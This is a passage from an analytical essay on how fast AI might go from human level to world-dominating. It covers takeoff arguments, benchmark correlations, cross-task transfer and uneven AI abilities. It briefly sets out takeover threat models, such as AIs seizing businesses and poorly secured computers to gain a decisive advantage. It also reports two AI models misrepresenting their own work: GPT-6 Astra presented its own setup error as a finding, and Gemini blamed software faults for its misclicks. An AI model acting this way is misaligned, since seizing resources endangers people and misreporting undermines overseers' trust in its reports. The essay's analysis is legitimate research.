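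After this basic training, developers train the models further by trial and error, often on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. This stage works as Hanson described if developers have to build new exercises for every skill, but it is closer to Yudkowsky's view if practice on a few kinds of exercise improves everything else.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay from the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, lists six landmark discoveries on the way to modern language models. They start with neural networks in the 1950s and end in 2024 with models that reason at length before they answer. Six is close to the number of insights Yudkowsky expected, but the discoveries took about seventy years, and none put its discoverers far enough ahead to dominate everyone else. The gap between human-level AI and AI that could dominate the world therefore depends less on how many insights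 AI needs than on how much one insight adds at once and how long its discoverers can keep it to themselves.

### Is the real method still undiscovered?

The researcher Steven Byrnes thinks language models are the wrong kind of AI to judge by. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that people have and language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning system of about 100 million repeating units. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he points to how much people have invented with one brain design, and he adds that this design has to fit in a small genome. A person can work out how to pilot an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, without anyone redesigning their brain.

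By contrast, he wrote that no AI could found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, and he expected that language models never would. He thinks researchers will eventually discover a learning method more like the brain's, probably in 5 to 25 years. He guesses they could then train a human-level AI from scratch on something like a single gaming graphics card.

Once an AI of the new kind does anything impressive that language models can't, he expects it to be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away from superintelligence. That research might take two years, or no time at all if a single training run produces both the first impressive result and superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a scenario that assumes language models keep improving, has millions of person-years of research between the same two points.

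Byrnes's reason is that language models get most of their ability by imitating human text. Imitation makes them useful early, but he thinks it stops helping much at the limits of what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did in chess and Go, so it would be unimpressive for most of its development. Once it understood things as well as people do, it would need little more than further training to surpass them. Developers could then enlarge it, speed it up and copy it. Byrnes imagines the result as a million fast, telepathic copies of the mathematician John von Neumann.

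If he is right, this superintelligence would be vastly more capable than human-level AI but take little extra effort to reach, and developers might pass the point at which AI could first dominate the world without noticing it.

He also argues that gradual steps wouldn't prevent an AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Weaker AIs might spend years taking every opportunity they could find, such as profitable businesses and poorly secured computers, but a much more capable AI would find opportunities they had missed. If progress came in three or five steps, he thinks at least one of them would be enough for an AI to overpower everything that came before. If capability grew a millionfold overall, each of three equal steps would be a factor of 100, and each of five would be a factor of about 16. His argument therefore assumes that a lead of that size is enough to dominate, which is what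 is in dispute.

### Replies to Byrnes

Several people replied in the comments on his post, and the most detailed critic argued that weak versions of a new method nearly always come before strong ones. Developers would combine the weak versions with language models and run them on huge clusters of chips. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would probably have used far more hardware to train a system that automated much of AI research. Language models also have a simple core, which the critic thought a 30-page guide could explain, yet developers needed years to make them as good as they are.

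The critic also questioned the comparison with AlphaZero. Programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability at chess and Go. From DeepMind's results, the critic estimated that going from a skilled Go player, two standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman one, 7.5 above it, would take about 30 to 300 times as much computing power. For AI in general, the critic expected a tenfold increase in computing power to add about 1.2 standard deviations around the level of the best humans. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing power.

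A second critic argued that because natural selection keeps a change only if it helps straight away, the brain's method probably consists of many parts that were each useful when they first appeared. If there were twenty parts, researchers might find a few, build a mediocre general AI, and then need a long time to find the rest. Somebody else pointed out that this may not hold for engineers who copy a finished machine. The steam engine developed through many cruder versions that worked, but a person who copies a modern one part by part may get nothing out of it until the last part is in place.

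Byrnes replied that early versions of the new method would be no better than language models, so few people would use or pay attention to them. He also doubted that adding imitation would help. In his example, Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand and asks him what he means. She would learn less if she automatically repeated it. The first critic answered that people learn a great deal from what others say and do, and that an AI could learn from far more of it than any person could.

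AI Impacts' argument about simple methods helps explain why Byrnes and one commenter disagree. Byrnes expects a jump because he thinks nobody has found the method yet. The commenter thought researchers essentially had. Several network designs now perform about as well as the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggested to the commenter that most progress comes from scale and that there may be no hidden method to find.

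Byrnes's prediction that language models will remain ordinary productivity tools, comparable to search engines, already looks doubtful in mathematics. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. Byrnes had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of something valuable and possibly simple that people had long failed to find. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled it. But computers can check answers in mathematics, which they can't do for a task like founding a company.

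Others agree that something is missing but don't expect such a sharp break. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has long argued that current models lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them less productive. But he also expects superintelligence by 2030 because AI may speed up AI research, as he explains in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

If language models keep taking over human work, a brain-like AI would arrive in a much more capable world than the one Byrnes describes. It would have to outmatch people who already had powerful AI, so the gap between human-level AI and AI that could dominate the world would be larger, even if his new method worked as he expects.

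### Where Hanson and Yudkowsky stand now

Neither man has changed his mind about the main question. Hanson restated his position in 2023, after chatbots became popular. He accepted that a single innovation probably lay behind each of the three great changes in human history, which he counts as the arrival of humans, farming and industry. But those were the three biggest innovations ever, and in each case large parts of the world advanced together. He expected the next such change to take roughly a decade, which he thought long enough for ordinary testing to reveal problems with AI.

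*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a MIRI statement that Yudkowsky co-wrote, says that AI with human-level generality is likely to lead quickly to superintelligence. It supports this with the example of Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. In an August 2026 debate with the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, Yudkowsky said that making superintelligent AI safe was beyond the reach of current human institutions (transcribed by gustaf, 2026, in *Transcript*).

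In 2014, Christiano thought it unlikely that one team would suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. In a November 2026 interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. He describes this happening through AI that improves AI, which doesn't require anyone to discover Byrnes's missing method.

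## Do AI systems get better at everything together?

Developers and independent groups test most new language models on the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with a fixed way of scoring the answers. The results form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and researchers can analyse it as they would people's exam scores.

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. This pattern, called the positive manifold, also appears in people's test scores, and in both cases it has several possible explanations. Researchers can narrow them down for AI by training a model on one kind of task and measuring how its other abilities change.

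### How closely do the scores go together?

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), an early study, compared the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Ilić and Gignac started with results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and removed near-copies. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of people. A general factor explained about 66% of the variance in the models' scores.

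The researchers expected to find four broader abilities beneath the general factor, similar to those in Carroll's hierarchy of human abilities, but found only one, which combined reading with specialist knowledge.

Part of the difference between AI systems and people comes from the tests. Most AI benchmarks have hundreds of questions, so luck affects the scores less. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The 12 tests also covered a narrow range of abilities, and none tested spatial ability. But even when psychologists give people only verbal tests, the scores correlate at just 0.55 to 0.60.

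The research group Epoch AI checked whether different kinds of benchmarks rank models in the same order. It sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other tasks. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79 when they were in the same category and 0.68 when they were in different categories. If coding and mathematics were largely separate skills for these models, the correlation across categories should be much lower than the correlation within them.

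Newer studies found the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used public leaderboard data from 6 July 2026, with complete results on twelve benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model at one setting for how much it reasons. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component explained 79% of the variance. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, but they didn't form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance.

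### One number for each model

Epoch AI uses this pattern to give each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. No model has been tested on every benchmark, because old models predate the newest benchmarks and new models get nearly everything right on the oldest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) links the benchmarks through the models tested on more than one.

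Their method assumes that each model has one level of capability. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which is how quickly scores rise as capability rises. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−slope × (capability − difficulty)</sup>)

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 130 should then score 27%, one at 150 should score 73%, and one at 170 should score 95%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known results. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and leaves out models with results on fewer than four benchmarks.

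Anyone can calculate an index of this kind, even for unrelated abilities. It is informative about the models only if it also predicts their separate scores, which it does quite well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what the single number misses. The first component explained about half the variance, and its largest weights were all positive and similar in size. That share of the variance is smaller than in the other studies, but the analysis covered a wider range of tasks, including operating a computer and understanding video.

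A second component was barely distinguishable from chance. Models scored high on it if they were good at office tasks and operating software but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

Anthropic had concentrated on models that write software and work as agents, but this apparently did not make them equally good at advanced mathematics. That is a small piece of evidence that developers have to work on some abilities separately. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* reported that Claude models were still better at software engineering than their general index scores implied, though the shortfall in mathematics had shrunk to less than one index point for Claude Opus 4.6 and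 4.7. The scores don't show whether Anthropic had put more work into mathematics or whether other improvements had carried over.

The separate indices also cannot show whether AI is improving at the same rate in mathematics and software engineering, because Epoch AI rescales each one to match the general index (*Domain-specific ECI*). They show which models are unusually good at mathematics, but not how fast models as a whole are getting better at it.

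Zhu measured how much a single number leaves out by hiding each of the four work benchmarks in turn and predicting its scores from the other eleven. The plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and summarising them with three factors raised this to 81%. The three factors consistently predicted better than the average with the best prediction methods, but worse with methods based on decision trees. Models have different strengths, but a model's average score is enough to predict most of its results.

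### Did the general factor weaken?

Krakauer argues that AI abilities rose together most closely in 2023 and early 2024 and have since begun to separate. He compared models from different periods on the same four benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Models released | Number of models | Average correlation | Variance explained by the first component |
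|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In the earliest of these periods, developers mostly used the same method, training larger models on more data. Later they began to specialise, and from September 2024 they released models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Krakauer suggests that these models weakened the link between the ability to search deeply for a solution and the ability to recall a wide range of facts.

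The last row of the table has only four models, too few to establish this. Scores from four models can have at most three components, so the first must explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores are random. A single unusual model could also change the result completely. Krakauer acknowledges that his test for whether a second factor is real can't be run on this group. In every larger group he tested, the test found just one factor.

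His comparison of the two earlier periods is somewhat better. Each period included seven models, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77% when he added a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Because each period lasted a year or less, general progress over time had little effect on either figure.

But the benchmarks could have caused some of the decline. Krakauer notes that a benchmark stops being informative once the leading models all score above 90%. If four models score 95%, 96%, 95% and 97% in arithmetic, the differences are mostly luck, and luck on one test doesn't correlate with scores on other tests. Zhu's data cover far more models and several harder benchmarks, and show a strong general factor as late as July 2026. But they include models released at different times, which makes the correlations stronger.

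Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. After this, competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). Many correlations between these two pairs were strongly negative, down to −0.80 between arithmetic and science. He concluded that the general factor hides trade-offs, with models gaining in one kind of task at the expense of another.

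The two groups may well be real, but the negative correlations come mostly from the calculation. Subtracting the general factor leaves only how far each model's scores are above or below its own overall level. A model that is above its level on some benchmarks must be below it on others, even if it beats every other model on all of them. If five such sets of scores always add up to zero and vary equally, their average correlation must be −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. (The variance of the total is 5*v* + 20*rv*, where *v* is the variance of each set and *r* is the average correlation, and it can be zero only if *r* is −0.25.)

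### What makes the scores go together?

At least four things could produce a general factor in AI systems, and more than one may be at work.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Many tasks use the same mechanism inside the model | Training on one task improves others |
| Larger models trained on more data are better at everything | Scores rise together when a developer changes only the scale |
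| Later models are better at everything, for unrelated reasons | Correlations disappear among models of the same age |
| Developers work on every benchmark separately | Models do badly on tests that nobody prepared them for |

Release dates explain part of the pattern. In Zhu's data, they account for about half of the variance in the general factor, a correlation of 0.71. If two benchmarks each correlated with release date at 0.71 and had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5. The actual average correlation was 0.79. When Zhu removed the effect of release dates, the general factor's share of what the benchmarks had in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range included no fall at all. Krakauer's first component fell from 90% to 77% after a similar correction on 19 models, and every pair of benchmarks still correlated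 positively.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argued that the general factor is largely a proxy for a model's size. He analysed 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks, ranging from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. In a standard analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variance the tasks had in common, and larger models tended to score higher on it.

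Kearns then tried a different analysis that included each model's number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. He also assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve, as Epoch AI does in its index. Three main factors replaced the dominant one, explaining 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. He concluded that the general factor had been an illusion.

His own results suggest that the curve made most of the difference. When he used it without any information about size, the three factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. When he instead removed the effect of size from each task's scores, the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Size also accounted for less than half of the variance in the dominant factor. Training data might explain some of the rest, since a model's parameter count doesn't show how much text it was trained on.

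A more direct test is to change the size of one model. Ilić and Gignac describe an experiment in which Google trained versions of its PaLM 2 model with about 4 to 16 billion parameters. Performance on 27 tests improved with size, though not at a steady rate on all of them.

If abilities improve together mainly because of scale, this may affect the gap between human-level AI and AI that could dominate the world in much the same way as a single shared mechanism would. All three of Kearns's main factors rose with model size. Counting and other simple tasks improved first, and tasks that require keeping track of many steps improved only in the largest models. A developer who kept enlarging a model would therefore improve all three, although not all at once. The lack of a shared mechanism would matter if developers could no longer increase scale, because they would then have to find another way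 to improve each ability.

The gap could be much larger if the correlations exist mainly because developers work to improve everything separately. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs all tasks, with a "contingent" world, in which developers do unrelated work on each ability because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both. Go programs such as AlphaGo fit the contingent world, while early language models fit the deep one because they outperformed specialised systems.

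If AI systems get better at many tasks together only because developers train them for each one, developers could still keep raising scores on every benchmark, but they would have to pay for each gain. They do spend heavily on specialised training data, including exercises for particular industries. This might be because training on one task helps little with others, or because it helps a lot, which makes the exercises worth buying.

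Epoch AI suggests looking for a benchmark that measures something unusual and doesn't appear in the training data, then checking whether scores on it correlate with the general factor. Outsiders can't easily do this because they don't know what developers trained their models on. Benchmarks that the best models do badly on also get more attention, so the known examples may be unrepresentative.

Haznitrama and colleagues came fairly close to such a test by adapting three psychological tests for AI. Models had to complete abstract patterns, search boxes for hidden tokens without repeating themselves, and sort cards by a rule that changed without warning. Across ten models, their combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on eleven standard benchmarks. But when the pattern test used pictures, its correlation with that average was only 0.09. Vision was also a weak point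 of models that scored high on Claudiness. Both findings suggest visual reasoning is partly separate from other abilities, though ten models are too few to estimate either correlation precisely.

Creativity may be partly separate too. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers 83 models and six creative domains, such as storytelling. Models that did well in one domain tended to do well in the others, and one factor explained 81.5% of the variance. This factor remained after the researchers controlled for the models' ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, so better reasoning alone doesn't explain the pattern.

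### Does training on one task improve others?

Most recent experiments on transfer use reinforcement learning, which trains language models by trial and error after they have learned to predict text. The training tasks are usually mathematics and computer code, because a program can check the answers.

Training studies in people found no far transfer, which is improvement on tasks unlike those practised. The results for AI systems are more encouraging for the single-skill view. *REASONING GYM* (2025) describes a collection of programs that generate puzzles. Training a model on games raised its scores by 21.8% on algebra and 13.1% on a category called cognition, neither of which it had practised, though it remained poor at the games themselves.

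Similarly, *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that a small model learned to use computer code while solving mathematics problems, and its answers to questions about physics, biology, business and philosophy changed in the same direction as its mathematics. The training taught it nothing about those subjects, so the researchers think it learned a general habit of using tools.

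The most recent of these experiments, from July 2026, suggests that transfer is common but uneven. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers mathematics, programming, general reasoning and SQL, a language for searching databases. Researchers trained models on one subject and tested them on each of the others. In nine of the twelve combinations, the trained model did better than the original. The comparison uses the accuracy the researchers could statistically guarantee, which is lower than the accuracy they measured.

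General reasoning improved whichever subject the model had practised. Practising mathematics helped other subjects the most, but mathematics gained the least from practice in other subjects, and practising SQL lowered the guaranteed accuracy in mathematics by 4 points. The guaranteed accuracy in SQL stayed below 13% unless the model had practised SQL.

Other experiments also found that some abilities need their own training. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that training on other subjects readily improved models' mathematics, programming and science, but did little for logic puzzles, predicting the results of simulations or working with tables. Text about these last three subjects is rarer in the data models first learn from. Training on one subject may therefore help a model use what it already knows about another, without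 teaching it much that is new.

The same researchers found that transfer was weaker on harder tests. Practising other subjects clearly improved performance on easy mathematics and programming problems, but made much less difference on problems from a difficult mathematics competition or on a demanding programming benchmark. This is a reason to doubt that the abilities an AI would need beyond human level will emerge as a by-product of other training. Those abilities are by definition harder than anything people can do, and nobody has written down examples of them.

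Training a model in one skill can also make it worse at others. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics made models better at puzzles but often worse at programming. Training on programming improved results on nearly all the other tests for a model already trained to follow instructions, but had mixed effects on a model without that training.

Some of these effects have little to do with ability. A model that had practised programming sometimes answered other questions in a format that the marking program couldn't read. Conversely, the models in *REASONING GYM* earned part of their reward for using the right format, which they learned early in training. Some apparent gains in algebra may therefore come from presenting answers correctly. To separate formatting from ability, researchers would have to compare the trained model with one that had practised only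 the format.

The earlier example with four abilities shows how much transfer could matter. Raising scores of 160, 120, 80 and 40 to at least 150 took 210 units of work when each unit raised one ability by one point and left the others unchanged. Suppose each unit also changes every other ability by a fixed amount, and developers choose the mix of training that takes the least work.

| Change in each of the other abilities | Units of work needed |
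|---|---|
| Loses 0.1 points | 286 |
| No change | 210 |
| Gains 0.2 points | 150 |
| Gains 0.5 points | 120 |
| Gains 1 point | 110 |

Perfect transfer would save 100 of the 210 units, and transfer of just one-fifth would save 60. Transfer could therefore make the work much easier even if the experiments don't show that abilities rise in step. But even a little interference between abilities would make the work considerably harder.

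This calculation assumes that developers can train the weakest ability directly. If they have no good exercises for it, they must rely entirely on transfer from other abilities. Raising the weakest ability from 40 to 150 would then take 550 units of work on the others, at one-fifth of a point per unit, and would be impossible with no transfer. Developers may face this problem with persuasion or long-term planning, because no program can easily check whether an attempt was good. All of these experiments tested models on questions whose answers researchers could mark, so they don't show whether practising mathematics would make an AI better at negotiating or running an organisation.

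## How uneven are AI systems compared with people?

Correlations among models show how AI systems rank against one another, but not how any of them compares with a person. Suppose three models and three people take two tests, one of science knowledge and one of visual puzzles.

| | Science | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 30 | 10 |
| Middling model | 60 | 30 |
| Strong model | 90 | 50 |
| First person | 20 | 85 |
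| Second person | 35 | 90 |
| Third person | 50 | 95 |

The two tests correlate perfectly among the models, where every extra 30 points in science come with 20 more in puzzles. They also correlate perfectly among the people, so a researcher who looked at either group alone would find a single general factor explaining all the variation in scores. Yet the person who scores lowest in puzzles beats the strongest model by 35 points on that test and trails it by 70 in science. Across all six test-takers, the correlation is about −0.2.

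So a strong general factor among models doesn't mean that their strengths and weaknesses match people's, or are getting closer to them. If later models stayed on the same line as these three, one with a perfect science score would get only 57 on the puzzles. To measure jaggedness, researchers have to test models and people on the same tasks.

### Four skills instead of one

In September 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, published an index that tries to do this. It builds on Epoch AI's single-score index but gives each model four ability scores. It also places nine tiers of human test-takers, from the average person to committees of experts, on the same four scales.

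A computer fits the scores much as it does for Epoch AI's index, except that each benchmark draws on the four skills in different proportions, and strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the computer couldn't find a stable solution. A compromise between the two versions predicted scores less well than the first. This hints that skills can substitute for one another on benchmarks, though there may have been too little data to fit the stricter version.

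One of the four skills covers older question-and-answer tests, which nobody has run on the newest models, so it is no use for comparing them with people. These are the results for the other three at the end of August 2026:

| Skill | Typical tests | Best models compared with people | Forecast if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science questions | Above every human tier | Already passed |
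| Long practical tasks | Freelance projects, software engineering | About level with skilled generalists | Past committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Abstract puzzles | Visual patterns with an unstated rule | Probably above the average person, below experts | Level with experts by spring 2027 |

The first result is less impressive than it looks. On one set of science questions, the best model scored 95% and experts 81%, while skilled generalists scored 22%, worse than guessing. But the index puts every model since 2023 above the human tiers, even though the models of 2023 were plainly not better scientists than experts. The researchers think these tests mostly reward recall across a whole field, which is more than any one person can learn.

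The index is based on little data. Only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks is filled, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Many different sets of four skills fitted those scores equally well. The researchers arrived at a single set only after adding assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones.

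Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently. In those four, people did worse at long practical tasks, so models were about to overtake even the committees of experts. The best models still scored below the average person at puzzles. The human scores for practical tasks come from a handful of measurements, so the forecast for 2027 deserves little weight. But in both groups of runs, people hold a bigger lead in abstract puzzles than in scientific knowledge.

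### Games without instructions

The puzzle scores in the index come mainly from the ARC-AGI tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet devised to measure reasoning about unfamiliar problems. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two untrained members of the public solved each task in the second version, while the best AI entry in the 2025 contest scored 24%. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the winner a year later scored 91%.

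ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, uses small games instead of still pictures. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by trying things. People can solve all of the games. The test also counts how many actions a player takes, so a system that succeeds only after many wasted actions scores badly.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup with the developer's own memory features |
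|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About three times as high, by OpenAI's account |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 had the best score when the test came out. The blogger ddxgz noted that spring that its successor, at 0.18%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at 0.43%, were no better. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported the standard figure for November, which comes from the test's organisers.

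The July result puzzled OpenAI, because GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the result to how the model was tested. The official setup threw away the model's reasoning after every action, as the news site The Decoder explains. OpenAI instead kept that reasoning and summarised older material when the conversation grew too long.

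The organisers now report results for two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, while in the other it can also use its developer's memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model, at low reasoning effort, scored 17.5% in the standard setup and 98.0% with the memory features. Much of what had looked like an inability to explore and plan was therefore difficulty in deciding what to write down.

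The second setup seems the fairer comparison because people don't forget their thoughts after each move. With its memory features, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to still distinguish people from machines even after machines could finish the games.

That doesn't mean the model is better than human experts at such problems, because the baseline comes from about 500 members of the public whom the organisers didn't choose for their skill at puzzles. The games also have fixed rules and definite endings, which ARC Prize contrasts with the open-ended real world.

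### Work for a demanding employer

In a test closer to ordinary employment, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work in October 2026, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague, and a score of 100% meant they would be happy to hand the task over to the model.

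In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models met 65% of the requirements. They warn that this doesn't mean AI is two-thirds of the way to doing the job, since the models may have met the easier requirements first. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style, but its chart was too crowded to read, while a human designer's was simple.

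A second round in November included newer models, and again none met the standard on any task. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's general index. Models with similar overall scores can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are. Even the benchmarks show some of this unevenness. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

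This test sets a high standard, because the models had to match specialists at their own jobs. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. A system could fail every task and still do most of them better than a typical office worker, so the result is strong evidence against human-level AI in the strict sense but much weaker evidence against it in the average sense.

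### Chess, piano and laundry

The sharpest contrasts between AI systems and people come from robotics. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models steered a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model practised five times and kept only the notes and code it wrote. It then tried the task ten more times in new rooms with different lighting and details.

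GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 attempts, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2. It succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart arriving on a conveyor. But all the models tested put a total of only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. People usually find loading a washing machine much easier than playing an unfamiliar tune from its notes.

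Models that handle a situation well in writing can also fail at it when they control a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models in both settings. The models almost always behaved safely when they read about a household situation and said what they would do. When they had to steer a simulated robot through the same situation, they often misread their surroundings. A small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, so the figure doesn't indicate how often this would happen in a real home. But it does show that knowing what is dangerous may not help a model that can't tell what the robot is holding.

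Yet robot control is improving extremely fast. Playground, a company that evaluates robot-control systems, tracks the odds that the best system will beat an older reference system. Those odds rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Precision tasks showed no measurable progress for a year, then the best system's odds on them rose 21-fold. But most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are slow.

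### Why are the abilities so uneven?

One proposed cause is that trial-and-error training works best where a program can check the answers. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, contrasts mathematics and programming with business strategy, where results may take years to appear, and with planning a child's summer from messy information about camps, dates and friends' plans. This fits Epoch AI's results, in which models did better at well-defined tasks such as data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. It also fits the speed of progress on ARC-AGI-3, since its games show whether the player has won.

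But a simulator can also check whether a sock is in a washing machine, and no model managed to put one there. A lack of data may matter more here. Bhamidipaty and colleagues point out that language models learned from a large part of the internet, and that no comparable data exists for robot movements.

Training data can also make a model look more capable than it is. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* reports that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. The essay also describes how researchers at Apple took a school problem about someone who picks kiwis on three days and added the irrelevant remark that five of the kiwis were rather small. Changes of this kind made the models they tested in 2025 do substantially worse. A pupil who understood the problem would probably ignore the remark. A model that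 has learned the usual form of the questions better than the subject can score high on one set of questions and low on a very similar set.

Missing context is another explanation for this unevenness. Toner has a colleague who manages grants at the university. The work doesn't require exceptional intelligence, but it does require using several awkward websites, working from guidance that is partly out of date, and knowing whom to ask for an exception. A programmer can paste a whole code base into a model, but nobody can paste in a colleague's understanding of an office. Toner adds that some work involves opponents who are trying to make the AI fail. Military systems always face this problem, but AI assistants for scientists rarely do.

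Much work that sounds purely mental depends on physical experience. Toner's husband is a chemist who builds and rebuilds his own apparatus. An experienced colleague could in principle advise him over a video call, so the advice counts as cognitive work, but the colleague's judgement comes from decades of handling equipment. Still, physical interaction alone can't explain the humanoid results, because GPT-6.2 Astra fitted a part onto a moving cart every time, and that task is as physical as loading laundry.

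### Will the unevenness last?

Toner expects the unevenness to last, because the causes she lists won't all go away at once. She accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most things or everything, but she disagrees with forecasters who project a trend to its endpoint and treat the steps along the way as unimportant. She thinks the order in which AI gains abilities will decide who gains power and who can respond, and that people will long remain useful for covering AI's weak points.

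She made this case in a 2025 talk, and some of her examples are already out of date. In one, Google's Gemini failed to sell T-shirts online because it was clicking in the wrong places, but it blamed software faults. By September 2026, OpenAI was publishing videos of GPT-6 Astra using a word processor and a government website fluently (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*).

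Several better-measured weak spots have also closed, or partly closed, within months:

| Weak spot | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar games (ARC-AGI-3) | 0.5% in March 2026 | 70% or 100% in November, depending on the setup |
| Slay the Spire, a strategy video game | Best models struggled to win | Over 90% of runs won at the basic difficulty six months later |
| Simple charts for Epoch AI | Part of the test of real work | Usually acceptable at the first try, so staff dropped the task |
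| Other work to Epoch AI's standard | No task in October 2026 | No task in November 2026 |
| Loading laundry with a humanoid | | No success in November 2026 |

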